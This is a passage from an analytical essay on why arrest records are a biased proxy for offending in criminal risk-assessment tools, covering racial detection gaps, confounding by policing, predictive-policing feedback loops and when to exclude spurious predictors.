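The chance of arrest can also change while behaviour stays the same. Some states and localities have ended arrests for cannabis possession, as the National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) notes. Butcher and colleagues studied six states that legalised cannabis and found that recorded incidents fell in all of them, but the enforcement ratio rose in four. Smoking in public, which police can easily see, is among the acts that remain illegal after legalisation. A tool fitted to arrests from before such a change would produce scores that reflect the old detection rates.

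### Why the direction reverses

Police usually learn of a robbery or assault from the victim. After that, an arrest depends on whether the victim and any witnesses help, and on how much work the police put in. An arrest for a drug offense usually depends on whether an officer stops and searches someone.

The same neighbourhood can therefore have a high arrest rate for drugs and a low one for robbery. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* cites evidence that frequent street stops and police misconduct erode trust. If so, heavy patrols could both increase drug arrests directly and reduce robbery arrests by making witnesses less willing to talk.

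Tools that predict any new arrest combine these opposite errors, and the total depends on the mix of offences. Suppose a Black group and a White group each include 1,000 people who commit a drug offence and 100 others who commit a simple assault. If the arrest rates for drugs are 4% for the Black group and 2% for the White group, and the rates for assault are the 43% and 57% from the 16 states, police will arrest 83 people in the Black group and 77 in the White group. With 200 assaults in each group instead of 100, they will arrest 126 and 134, so the White group now looks more dangerous, even though the two groups behave identically in both cases.

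### The case for trusting violent arrests

Many researchers who test risk tools accept that drug arrests are a poor measure of offending and count only arrests for violent offences. They argue that victims' descriptions of offenders match the people police arrest, that police do not arrest Black violent offenders at higher rates than White ones, and that officers have little discretion when the offence is serious. If all three claims are true, the high share of Black people among those arrested for violence reflects who commits violent offences.

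*Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons* (Beck and Blumstein, 2017) gives the best-known evidence for the premise about victims. In the National Crime Victimization Survey, victims of non-fatal violence described 33.0% of offenders in 2010 as Black, and Black people made up 31.9% of adults arrested for those offences. The figures were also close for each offence, including robbery (53.8% and 51.5%) and aggravated assault (32.5% and 32.4%).

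*Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) repeated the comparison and separated out the offences that police knew about.

| Share who were Black, 2018 | All offenders victims described | Offenders in incidents reported to police | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-fatal violence | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| Rape, robbery and aggravated assault | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |

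The match in the bottom row may come from two differences that cancel out. The Black share rises from 35.9% to 42.8% among reported incidents, which suggests that victims are more likely to report offences by Black offenders. It then falls to 36.1% among arrests, which fits the lower arrest rates in the 16 states. The survey is too small to confirm this, because neither of its figures differs significantly from the arrest figure.

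The match is worse for Hispanic people, who were 21.4% of those arrested for the three serious offences but 12.0% of offenders in reported incidents. This may be partly because victims often cannot tell whether an attacker is Hispanic.

In 2018, Black people were 12.5% of the population and 28.9% of the violent offenders described in the victim surveys. This is evidence that Black people commit violent offences at a higher rate, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. Beck and Blumstein point to causes such as socioeconomic status and job opportunities.

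But matching national shares do not show that individuals have the same chance of arrest. Suppose half the robbers in each racial group live in a city where 20% of robberies lead to an arrest, and half in a city where 60% do. The racial shares of robbers and arrests will match, yet a robber in the second city is three times as likely to be arrested for a robbery as one in the first. Beck and Blumstein wanted to explain the racial make-up of prisons, and averages may be enough for that, but a risk tool scores individuals and can be wrong about them even when the averages are right.

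The 16-state data support the premise about arrest rates, but a lower arrest rate for Black offenders is also a bias, which makes the tool err in the other direction. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite a meta-analysis by Kochel, Wilson and Mastrofski, which found that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than White ones. These findings can both be true because NIBRS includes many reported offences where police never find a suspect, whereas studies of officers' decisions start when police already have one.

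Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger held more of the circumstances fixed by studying crimes that Black and White offenders committed together, so the victim, the place and the police force were the same for both. In these cases the Black partner was more likely to be arrested, although Lantz and Wenger's wider data showed fewer arrests when the offender was Black. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* calls the difference between partners slight. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Lantz and Wenger's study for a claim that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

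Beck and Blumstein themselves list aggravated assault among the offences where police and prosecutors have more discretion. Even an officer with no choice about whom to arrest can act only if someone has identified a suspect, which depends on witnesses and on how many detectives the department assigns. So discretion can be limited and the arrest rate can still be 19% for robberies by Black offenders and 36% for those by White offenders.

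Violent arrests are probably a better measure than drug arrests for comparing racial groups nationally. But they can still be badly wrong for comparing two defendants from different cities, or with different kinds of violence in their past.

### Why a correction can widen the racial gap

One correction is to divide each group's rearrest rate by its detection rate. For drug offences, this would usually shrink racial gaps. Suppose 4% of Black people and 2% of White people leaving a jail have a new drug arrest within a year, and the detection rates are 10% and 5%. Then 40% of each group committed a drug offence.

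For robbery, the same arithmetic can widen the gap. Suppose 3.8% of the Black group and 3.6% of the White group have a new arrest for robbery, a gap of 0.2 percentage points. If victims report every robbery and the arrest rates are 19% and 36%, as in the 16 states, then 20% of the Black group and 10% of the White group committed one, a gap of 10 percentage points.

The wider gap may still be wrong for any particular person. In Nashville, Black and White offenders have similar arrest rates for simple assault. If designers corrected scores there with the 16-state averages of 43% for Black offenders and 57% for White offenders, a Black man's score would rise by a third relative to that of a White man with the same record, even though police were equally likely to catch either of them. The correction would penalize him for the low arrest rate in Memphis. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy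 for Offense* warns that a careless correction could worsen a tool's disparities for this sort of reason.

Correcting by city and offence would be better, but arrest rates per offence still do not show how likely a particular offender is to be arrested. NIBRS does not identify offenders, so ten robberies could have been committed by ten people or by one. Criminologists who have interviewed prisoners and followed offenders over time find that most offenders commit a few crimes a year, while a small group commits more than 100 and has a low risk of arrest for each crime.

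When the chance of arrest per crime varies between people, those who commit more crimes may not be more likely to be caught. If a man commits ten robberies with a 2% chance of arrest each time, he has an 18% chance of at least one arrest. A less skilled robber who commits two, with a 10% chance each time, has a 19% chance. A tool that predicts arrest would rank them about equally.

### From arrest to conviction and prison

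For tools that predict reconviction or a return to prison, it also matters whether some people's arrests are more likely than others' to end in a conviction. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this chance differs by race. They say that Black people have a much higher arrest rate for violent crime than White people but a lower conviction rate, which they take as a sign that police arrest Black people on weaker grounds. However, their arrest figures are from 2015 and their conviction figures are from 2006, so the comparison does not follow the same cases from arrest to conviction. Even if the years matched, a low conviction rate could be due to witnesses refusing to testify, which is little evidence of whether the person committed the offence.

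Beck and Blumstein studied a later step, from arrest to a new prison term, using 2011 data from 40 states. They compared the ratio of Black to White people among those arrested with the ratio among those sentenced to prison. For aggravated assault, the ratio at arrest was 0.66 times the ratio at prison entry, so Black people arrested for this offence were about 1.5 times as likely to go to prison for it as White people arrested for it.

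The table below compares these figures with the arrest rates from the 16 states. Each number is the rate for Black people divided by the rate for White people, so 1 means no difference.

| Offence | Arrest after a known offence | Prison after an arrest | Both steps combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Rape | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Robbery | 0.53 | 1.30 | 0.69 |
| Aggravated assault | 0.71 | 1.52 | 1.08 |

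The combined figures are rough, since the two datasets cover different states and years and define rape differently, but they suggest that the choice of recorded outcome can change the direction of the bias. For aggravated assault, a tool that predicts rearrest would tend to underestimate Black offenders' risk of reoffending relative to White offenders', while a tool that predicts a return to prison might slightly overestimate it. For drug possession, both outcomes would bias predictions in the same direction, because Black people are more likely than White people to be arrested and then about 1.4 times as likely to go to prison.

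Pretrial detention can make similar cases end differently. A man in jail may get home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting for trial, while a man on bail lacks that incentive. Suppose the detection rate at arrest is 20% for everyone, and 60% of guilty defendants on bail are convicted, compared with 75% of those in jail. The detection rate for reconviction is then 12% for people on bail and 15% for people in jail. Innocent defendants in jail have the same reason to plead guilty, so false records increase too. Any such effect would fall unevenly by race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study of felony defendants by McIntyre and Baradaran, which found a gap of about 11% between the rates at which courts held Black and White defendants before trial.

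The higher imprisonment rates in Beck and Blumstein's data need not come from bias by judges. More serious offences within the same category and weaker legal defence for poorer defendants could each explain some of the difference. Beck and Blumstein also mention longer criminal records, which judges often consider when they choose between probation and prison. Those records can include arrests for minor offences that depended on where police patrolled. A man whom police once caught with marijuana may therefore go to prison for a later assault, while a man who used marijuana at home gets probation for a similar assault.

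## How selection by police and courts creates confounding

A risk tool uses past records to predict future ones, and police and courts help produce both. If officers patrol a man's street heavily this year and next, he is more likely to be arrested in each year. The first arrest will then help predict the second, even if it doesn't help predict whether he will commit another crime.

### One cause behind two arrests

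The example now covers two years for the 1,000 people in Northside and the 1,000 in Southside, with the same yearly offending rate (40%) and detection rates (50% and 25%) as before. In this version, offending does not persist, so someone who offends in the first year is no more likely than anyone else to offend in the second.

In the first year, police arrest 200 people in Northside and 100 in Southside. In the second year, they arrest 40 of those 200 again and 10 of those 100, or 16.7% of the 300. They also arrest 250 of the 1,700 people who had no arrest in the first year, or 14.7%. So a prior arrest predicts a new one, but the small gap comes entirely from policing, because people with and without a prior arrest offend at the same rate.

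Within Northside the gap disappears, because everyone there has a 20% chance of a new arrest, whatever happened the year before. Neighbourhood is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two things move together. Courts can be confounders too. If prosecutors in one county rarely drop a case, people there will tend to have more prior convictions and more reconvictions than people who behave the same way in the next county.

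Zanger-Tishler and colleagues draw the general case as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. It has five variables: the level of policing where a person lives, his past and future behaviour, and his past and future arrests. Arrows run from policing to past and future arrests, and from behaviour in each period to arrests in that period. Past and future behaviour are linked because people who have offended tend to continue. Arrows also run from policing to behaviour, in case heavily policed neighbourhoods have more crime.

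Some direct evidence supports the arrows from policing to arrests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study by Cai and others, who used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much drivers actually sped. The number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after Cai and others adjusted for this.

### How much of the link is policing

In the supplement to their paper, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn the graph into two equations for arrests:

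past arrests = α × policing + γ × past behaviour + other influences

future arrests = α × policing + γ × future behaviour + other influences

Every variable is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. α is the effect of policing on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, δ is how strongly behaviour persists, and β is the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour. In the main simulation, α, γ and δ are all 0.4, and β varies. The simplest case is β = 0, where people in heavily policed places behave the same as people elsewhere.

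The covariance of two variables measures how far they move together, and on this scale it equals their correlation. The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out a way to read it off such a graph: find each path that connects the two variables, multiply the strengths along it, and add up the results. (Paths where two arrows meet head to head do not count.) Two paths connect past arrests to future arrests:

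- through policing: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- through behaviour: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

The total is 0.224, and policing contributes about 71% of it. If behaviour did not persist, the path through behaviour would contribute nothing, and only the 0.16 from policing would remain. Past arrests would still predict future arrests but would not be correlated with future behaviour.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues chose 0.4 for illustration, so the 71% is not an estimate for any real city. Other values give quite different results, as the table shows with γ still at 0.4 and β at 0.

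| Effect of policing (α) | Persistence of behaviour (δ) | Covariance from policing | Covariance from behaviour | Policing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.128 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.064 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.128 | 24% |

A defender of risk tools could also object to setting β at 0, since police departments often send patrols to places because they have more crime. If β is also 0.4, the covariance rises to about 0.378. Policing raising both arrest counts contributes 0.16, and behaviour raising both contributes about 0.09. The other 0.128 comes from paths where policing raises one count and behaviour raises the other, so it can't be assigned to either one alone. In a city like that, the share of the prediction due to policing has no single value, even for someone who knows every number in the model.

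### Two people with the same record

Past arrests are also a collider, which is a common effect of two causes, in this case policing and past behaviour. Unlike a confounder, a collider should not be held fixed. Comparing people within one neighbourhood holds the confounder fixed and removes a false link between past and future arrests, whereas comparing people with the same number of past arrests holds the collider fixed and creates a link between policing and behaviour.

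Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with two people who have the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If police detect half of all offences there, a person commits six offences on average for every three arrests. If they detect a tenth of offences where the other person lives, the average is 30. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has therefore probably offended less and, if behaviour persists, will probably offend less in future. But he is more likely to be arrested again.

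In the linear model with β = 0, policing and past behaviour are uncorrelated in the population but have a correlation of −0.19 among people with the same arrest record. The negative correlation matters because a risk tool that uses prior arrests always compares people with the same record. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use this correlation to derive a rule for when designers should leave a feature out.

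### Who gets into the data

Designers fit risk tools to records of people whom police have arrested or courts have convicted or imprisoned, not to the general population. Whether someone appears in these records depends on both their behaviour and enforcement, so the data are conditioned on a collider before anyone analyses them.

Suppose two towns, Eastgate and Westgate, have 1,000 offenders each. In both towns, half the offenders commit four offences a year and half commit one. Each offence independently has a 50% chance of leading to arrest in Eastgate and a 10% chance in Westgate.

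| | Eastgate | Westgate |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent offenders with an arrest | 469 of 500 | 172 of 500 |
| Occasional offenders with an arrest | 250 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Frequent offenders' share of all people with an arrest | 65% | 77% |
| Average offences per person with an arrest | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Share of them with a new arrest next year, if they behave the same | 79% | 29% |

Police in Eastgate catch nearly all the frequent offenders and half of the occasional ones. Police in Westgate mostly catch people who offend often enough to give them several chances at an arrest, so the people in Westgate's files are more active offenders on average. But a researcher who measures reoffending by new arrests will conclude that Westgate's group is much safer than Eastgate's, because Westgate's police miss more of the new offenses.

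The standard account of this kind of error is the economist James Heckman's *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979), which treats the bias from a non-random sample as an ordinary case of leaving a variable out of a regression. The omitted variable is the average effect of selection on the people who got into the sample. In the example, the average offender commits 2.5 offences a year in both towns, but the average for people with an arrest is 0.46 higher in Eastgate and 0.82 higher in Westgate, purely because of who gets caught. A researcher who counted these people's offences perfectly but left out the effect of selection would conclude that living in Westgate makes offenders more active.

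To apply Heckman's remedy, the researcher first estimates each person's chance of getting into the sample, then uses that estimate to calculate a correction term and adds it to the regression. Estimating that chance requires data on people who did not get in, and an arrest file has no data on people whom police never arrested. The method is more practical for later steps, such as the one from arrest to prison, because arrest files include people who never went to prison. Even there, it depends on assumptions about unmeasured influences, and it corrects only for who is in the file, not for offences missing from those people's records.

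Selection by courts can also make unrelated traits look related. Suppose a judge sends people to prison if their offence is serious or their record is long. Of 1,000 people with a conviction, 20% committed a serious offence and 20% have a long record, and the two are unrelated. The judge imprisons 360 people. Of the 200 prisoners with long records, 40 committed a serious offence. All 160 prisoners with short records did, because nothing else would have put them in prison. In a file of prisoners, a long record would therefore look like a sign of less serious offending.

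### Chicago children born a few years apart

If a tool's accuracy depends partly on enforcement, the tool should become less accurate when enforcement changes. This can be tested in Chicago, where drug arrests fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020 and arrests for disorder fell by nearly 100%, according to the sociologist Robert Sampson. In *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026), he adds that children born in the mid-1990s were arrested by age 20 at half the rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s.

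In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used these children to test how accurate a prediction model remains after such a change. They had detailed interviews and arrest records for 1,057 people from a representative sample of Chicago neighbourhoods. They fitted models to the older group, born between 1979 and 1988, to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. Then they applied the same models to the younger group, born in the mid-1990s.

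The simpler model used six well-known risk factors, including sex, race, self-control and family poverty. For the older group, its predicted probabilities closely matched the actual arrest rates, and its AUC was 0.726. For the younger group, its AUC fell to 0.669 and it overpredicted arrest by about 89%. A model with 35 features had a higher AUC for the younger group, 0.712, but still overpredicted arrest by 56%.

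Rankings changed as well. Montana and colleagues fitted new models to the younger group and compared the quarter of people ranked riskiest by those models with the quarter ranked riskiest by the old ones. On average, the two quarters shared only 53% of their members. Different kinds of model fitted to the older group agreed much more, with overlaps of 65% to 98%. Lowering everyone's score is therefore not enough to repair an old tool.

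Some risk factors changed direction between the two groups. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant, for example, was associated with a lower chance of arrest in the older group and a higher chance in the younger group. Having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor. The estimates for being male and having low self-control barely changed.

Most real tools rely on criminal history. An earlier paper on the same project, Neil, Sampson and Nagin's *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (2021), left open whether including it would solve the problem. Montana and colleagues tested this by adding arrests at ages 17 and 18 as a feature and predicting arrests from 19 to 24. The overprediction shrank but did not go away. It also appeared within each of the three racial and ethnic groups they studied, so it is a different problem from racial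 bias.

Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the data, which found that changes in behaviour and changes in enforcement contributed about equally to the fall in arrests. If arrests halve and the two causes have equal effects, offending and the detection rate each fall by about 29%. An old tool therefore overpredicts partly because people offend less.

The researchers got nearly identical results when they left out drug arrests, where officers have a lot of discretion. Leaving out those arrests doesn't remove the effect of enforcement, though, because arrests for disorder also depend heavily on what officers choose to pursue, and those fell even more steeply.

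The Chicago sample also represents the general population, and Montana and colleagues say that researchers still need to repeat the test on people with arrests or convictions. Real tools do stay in use long enough for the problem to arise. From 2003 to 2020, New York City used a tool without updating it to predict which defendants would miss court.

### From Kentucky to Florida and back

Applying a model to data from another place is a similar test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, fitted models to records from Kentucky and from Broward County, Florida, then tested the models from each place on the other's data. The recorded outcome was a new charge within two years that ended in a conviction.

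Standard machine-learning models fitted to Kentucky records had AUCs in Broward that were 0.035 to 0.060 lower than those of models fitted to Broward's own records. When Broward models were used in Kentucky, the loss was 0.051 to 0.086. For simpler models that a judge could read and check, the loss was as much as 0.120. These losses are large, because real tools often have AUCs of around 0.7.

The simplest models, tables of three yes-or-no questions worth one point each, show how much the two places differ. In Broward, a person gets a point for being 31 or younger, for having at least four prior misdemeanour charges, and for having had a charge in the last three years. Kentucky's table leaves out age and uses only the number of prior arrests, with a point each for reaching two, three and five. The rate of new convictions is highest for people in their early to mid thirties in Kentucky, and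 for people aged 18 to 29 in Broward.

People in Kentucky may stop offending later in life, or police and courts there may be slower to convict young people or more likely to convict those who already have long records. Wang and colleagues list many other differences between the two places, including climate, schools, prosecution practices and judges' views. Their test shows that the link between features and reconviction varies from place to place, but it can't show how much of the variation is due to enforcement.

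Passing such a test wouldn't show that a tool is free of this confounding either. If police in every city patrol poor neighbourhoods more heavily, a model that has learned this pattern in one city will also predict arrests well in the next, as long as the patrols stay the same. Tests across times and places can reveal only the part of the enforcement effect that varies between them.

### Patrols that follow the records

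So far we have treated policing in each place as fixed. But police departments use crime records to decide where to patrol, so the records also affect later policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this mathematically with one officer and two areas, A and B.

The model works like drawing balls from an urn. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and a police officer goes to the matching area. If he finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, which makes him slightly more likely to return.

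When both areas have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this. Each area's final share of patrols is random, with odds that depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The result is worse when the rates differ even slightly. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, area B eventually gets all of the patrols.

Real departments also hear about crimes from residents, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues find that such reports weaken the feedback without removing it. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in area A and 20% in area B, so area A has a third of the crime. By their formula, area A gets 27% of the patrols if reports and the officer's own discoveries have equal weight, but only 9% if discoveries have nine-tenths of the weight. Feedback should therefore be much stronger for drug offences, which police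 mostly discover themselves, than for burglary or robbery.

Ensign and colleagues built on a simulation by Lum and Isaac, who applied the commercial program PredPol to drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac compared its predictions with the likely locations of drug users, which they estimated from public health surveys. The program kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further and further from the true pattern of drug use.

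*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Feedback occurred both with predictive programs and with the older method of sending officers to places with many past crimes. The predictive programs were more accurate and less biased on average over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster. In some cases, including PredPol when it was trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. So feedback magnifies whatever pattern the records start with, which may not be the pattern critics expect.

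Semsar and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when a predictive program chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. The trial found no sign of racial bias in arrests. It is better evidence of what officers do than a simulation is, but it did not test whether patrols become more concentrated after the program has been used for a long time. If the analysts and the program relied on the same skewed records, comparing them would not reveal the skew.

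Because of this feedback, people in the more heavily patrolled area collect more prior arrests. Their risk scores and their chance of a new arrest both rise, even if their behaviour never changes.

### When an arrest changes the person

Contact with police and courts may also change behaviour. Seth Prins, an epidemiologist, used data on 500 Pittsburgh boys whom researchers had followed from age 7 to 28. According to *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, the boys' antisocial attitudes, antisocial behaviour and number of antisocial friends increased after each arrest or conviction. Many risk tools measure these same things.

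Prins adjusted for school performance, mental health, parental supervision and neighbourhood, and some of his models also ruled out confounding by stable traits he had not measured. Events that change a boy's life at a particular time could still confound the results. For example, joining a gang between two interviews could lead both to an arrest and to more antisocial friends.

Similar evidence exists for prison and for street stops, although it also has weaknesses. In *Compounding Injustice*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Laufer (2019) found signs in Philadelphia court records that incarceration leads to more convictions later, after controlling for known risk factors. But more convictions could mean that former prisoners commit more crime or that police watch them more closely.

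Self-reports avoid that problem. *Police stops to reduce crime*, a review of street stops, combined four studies with 11,402 people in total. It found that people stopped by police later reported more crime and delinquency than people who weren't stopped, a difference equivalent to roughly 15 percentage points. However, officers do not stop people at random, so some of this difference may have existed before the stops.

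In the causal graph, this effect would be an extra arrow from past arrests to future behaviour. Suppose its strength is 0.2, and the other numbers in the linear model stay at 0.4 with β at 0. The new path adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the covariance of past and future arrests, raising it from 0.224 to 0.304. Future behaviour now accounts for 0.144 of the total, but more than half of this share comes from behaviour caused by the earlier arrest.

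A tool that gives someone a high score because of such an arrest is right about the risk. But if a judge jails him in response, that could raise his risk further, and his next score will be higher. Sampson calls this cycle the "character trap" because officials treat the record as a sign of a fixed criminal character, and the label cuts the person off from work and relationships that might have kept him out of trouble.

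Montana and colleagues recommend updating prediction tools often, which would stop designers from applying arrest rates from the 1990s to people who grew up later. But feedback complicates this remedy, because each update uses arrests and convictions from years when the previous version influenced who went to jail. If those decisions changed people's behaviour, or how closely police watched them, the updated tool's risk scores will include those effects as if they were characteristics of the people themselves.

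## Predictors that track policing more than behaviour

In a city where police patrol some areas much more heavily than others, a man's address can help predict whether he will be arrested without helping to predict whether he will commit a crime. Such a feature is a spurious predictor because it predicts the recorded outcome only through detection.

Designers who choose features by their association with the recorded outcome will pick up spurious predictors along with useful ones. The designers of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, chose its 43 features partly this way. They started in 2009 with more than 100 candidates, tested how closely each was associated with outcomes such as recidivism, and also asked experts, according to Singh and Castillo.

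If a risk tool predicts rearrest, adding the missing information about police patrols as a feature will raise the scores of people who live where police patrol more, because the tool uses every coefficient to calculate a score. Researchers who estimate the causal effect of a past arrest often add a confounder like this to their regression, but they interpret only the coefficient for past arrests.

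### Adding neighbourhood to a record of prior arrests

Suppose that offending in Northside and Southside now persists from one year to the next. In each neighbourhood, 500 people have a 60% chance of offending in any year and the other 500 have a 20% chance. The average chance of offending is still 40%, and the detection rates are still 50% and 25%. The model uses arrests in the first year to predict arrests in the second.

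In Northside, police arrest 150 of the high-risk people in the first year (500 × 60% × 50%) and 50 of the low-risk people. Three-quarters of the people with a prior arrest are therefore high-risk, and the average chance of reoffending among everyone with a prior arrest is 50% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%). The same method gives the other figures.

| Group | People | Chance of a new arrest | Chance of reoffending |
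|---|---|---|---|
| Northside, prior arrest | 200 | 25% | 50% |
| Northside, no prior arrest | 800 | 18.75% | 37.5% |
| Southside, prior arrest | 100 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Southside, no prior arrest | 900 | 9.7% | 38.9% |

A model that uses both prior arrest and neighbourhood scores each group by its chance of a new arrest. A Northside resident with no prior arrest scores 18.75%, and a Southside resident with a prior arrest scores 12.5%. Their true risks of reoffending are 37.5% and 50%, so the model ranks them in the wrong order.

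| Model | AUC for rearrest | AUC for reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Prior arrest only | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Prior arrest and neighbourhood | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Prior arrest and neighbourhood, with each score divided by the detection rate | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Adding neighbourhood makes the model much better at predicting rearrest and slightly worse at predicting reoffending. The last row shows the result if a designer knew the detection rates and divided each score by the local rate to get the true risk. This model ranks reoffenders better than the other two, but its AUC for rearrest is below 0.50, so a designer who compared the three models on arrest records would reject it first.

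The last row also shows that neighbourhood carries a little information about reoffending. Among people with no prior arrest, those in Northside are slightly less likely to reoffend, because a clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where police catch more offenders. But the model fitted to arrests raises their risk scores for living there.

### When to leave a feature out

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a theorem that gives a general condition for leaving a feature out. Suppose a tool already uses some features, X, and a designer is thinking of adding another, Z. Let Y be 1 for someone who reoffends and 0 for someone who does not. The short score, S, is the share of people with the same X who have a recorded outcome. The long score, L, is the share among people with the same X and the same Z. The error of a score is the average of (score − Y)² over everyone. Then:

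error of L − error of S = E[Var(L | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(L, Y | X)]

Here E means an average over everyone, and "| X" means that the variance or covariance is among people with the same X.

The first term measures how far Z spreads out the scores of people who would otherwise have the same score. It is never negative, and it equals the amount by which adding Z reduces the error for the recorded outcome. So the more Z improves predictions of the record, the more it adds to the error for reoffending, unless the second term offsets this, which it can do only if Z moves people's scores in the same direction as their true risk.

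Y² appears in both squared errors, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other, leaving E[L²] − E[S²] − 2(E[LY] − E[SY]). Among people with the same X, the average of L is S, just as the arrest rates of two neighbourhoods average to the rate for the city. Within each such group, the average of L² minus the square of the average of L is the variance of L, so the first difference equals E[Var(L | X)]. By the same reasoning, E[LY] − E[SY] equals E[Cov(L, Y | X)].

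So if L has zero or negative covariance with reoffending among people with the same X, adding Z makes predictions of reoffending worse, provided it changes the scores at all. If Z is a single feature that enters the score linearly, the designer should leave it out when its covariances with the recorded outcome and with reoffending, given X, have opposite signs. She should also leave it out when its covariance with reoffending, given X, is zero, because it is then a purely spurious predictor. Adding such a predictor raises the error for reoffending by exactly as much as it lowers the error for the record.

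In the example, adding neighbourhood to prior arrest reduces the error for rearrest by 0.00225. The covariance with reoffending is slightly negative, so the second term adds another 0.00053, and the error for reoffending rises by 0.00278.

Adding a feature can also increase the error when it moves the scores in the right direction, because it can move them much too far. In the linear case, the formula implies that if Z's covariance with the record is positive, adding Z increases the error whenever its covariance with reoffending is less than half that amount.

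Zanger-Tishler and colleagues apply the rule to their linear model of policing, behaviour and arrests, where X is past arrests and Z is the level of policing in a neighbourhood. With the main strengths at 0.4 and no effect of neighbourhood on behaviour (β = 0), the covariances given past arrests are:

- neighbourhood and future arrests: 0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4 = +0.31
- neighbourhood and future behaviour: 0 − 0.16 × 0.4 = −0.06

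In each line, the first number is the covariance before past arrests are held fixed. The amount subtracted is the product of the two variables' covariances with past arrests. The second result is negative because past arrests are a collider, so of two people with the same record, the one in the heavily policed area has probably offended less.

The model's equations also show that fitting to arrests distorts the weights. Fitted to future arrests, the long model gives past arrests a weight of 0.08 and neighbourhood a weight of 0.37. Fitted to future behaviour, it would give them 0.19 and −0.08. The error for behaviour is 0.98 for the short model and 1.14 for the long one. In this case, the long model is less accurate than giving everyone the same average score, which would produce an error of 1.00.

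The result depends on β. Neighbourhood's covariance with behaviour turns positive when β reaches about 0.09, so the sign rule stops applying there. But neighbourhood still does more harm than good until β reaches about 0.38, when its link with behaviour is strong enough to outweigh the distortion. A designer can calculate the covariance with arrests from her data, but she has to make an assumption about the covariance with behaviour.

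### Felony arrests and medical costs

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their short model used age and the number of past arrests. The long model also included whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests. They fitted both models to real rearrests.

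Nobody knew which of these people had actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a chance of reoffending based on this formula, which a logistic curve turns into a probability:

−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × (1 if the arrest was in a high-policing district, otherwise 0)

The number ρ sets how the district relates to reoffending among people of the same age and record. Outside such a district, a 30-year-old with one past arrest has a 31% chance of reoffending. Inside one, the chance is 14% if ρ is −1 and 55% if ρ is +1.

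The short model had the higher AUC for simulated reoffending when ρ was negative, and the long model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. This supports the theorem's logic with a different measure of accuracy, but it can't show which model is better in the real county, because the researchers chose the value of ρ. They also set the weights for age and past arrests to roughly match those in a regression on real rearrests. The simulation therefore assumes that age and past arrests predict offending in about the same way as they predict arrest, and that only the district can predict arrest differently from offending. If past arrests also reflect policing, as they do in the linear model, the short and long models could both be less accurate than the simulation suggests.

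Medical data allowed a more direct test. Some health systems use a commercial tool to find the sickest patients and give them extra care, but the tool predicts future medical costs. Obermeyer and others had shown that it passes over Black patients who are as sick as the White patients it selects, because less money is spent on Black patients' care.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues fitted two models to predict patients' future costs. The long model used 150 features, including past costs, race, sex and age. The short model used only the 128 that described the patient's current health. They checked which model was better at finding patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The short model found more of them at every programme size and also selected more Black patients.

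This is stronger evidence than the felony test because the researchers did not invent the link between the features and the outcome, but it has limits. To protect patients' privacy, the public data are a synthetic copy that roughly preserves the original's statistical patterns. The researchers also removed 22 features at once, so the test does not show which removals caused the harm. And a criminal record is a less certain guide to future crime than current health is to future health.

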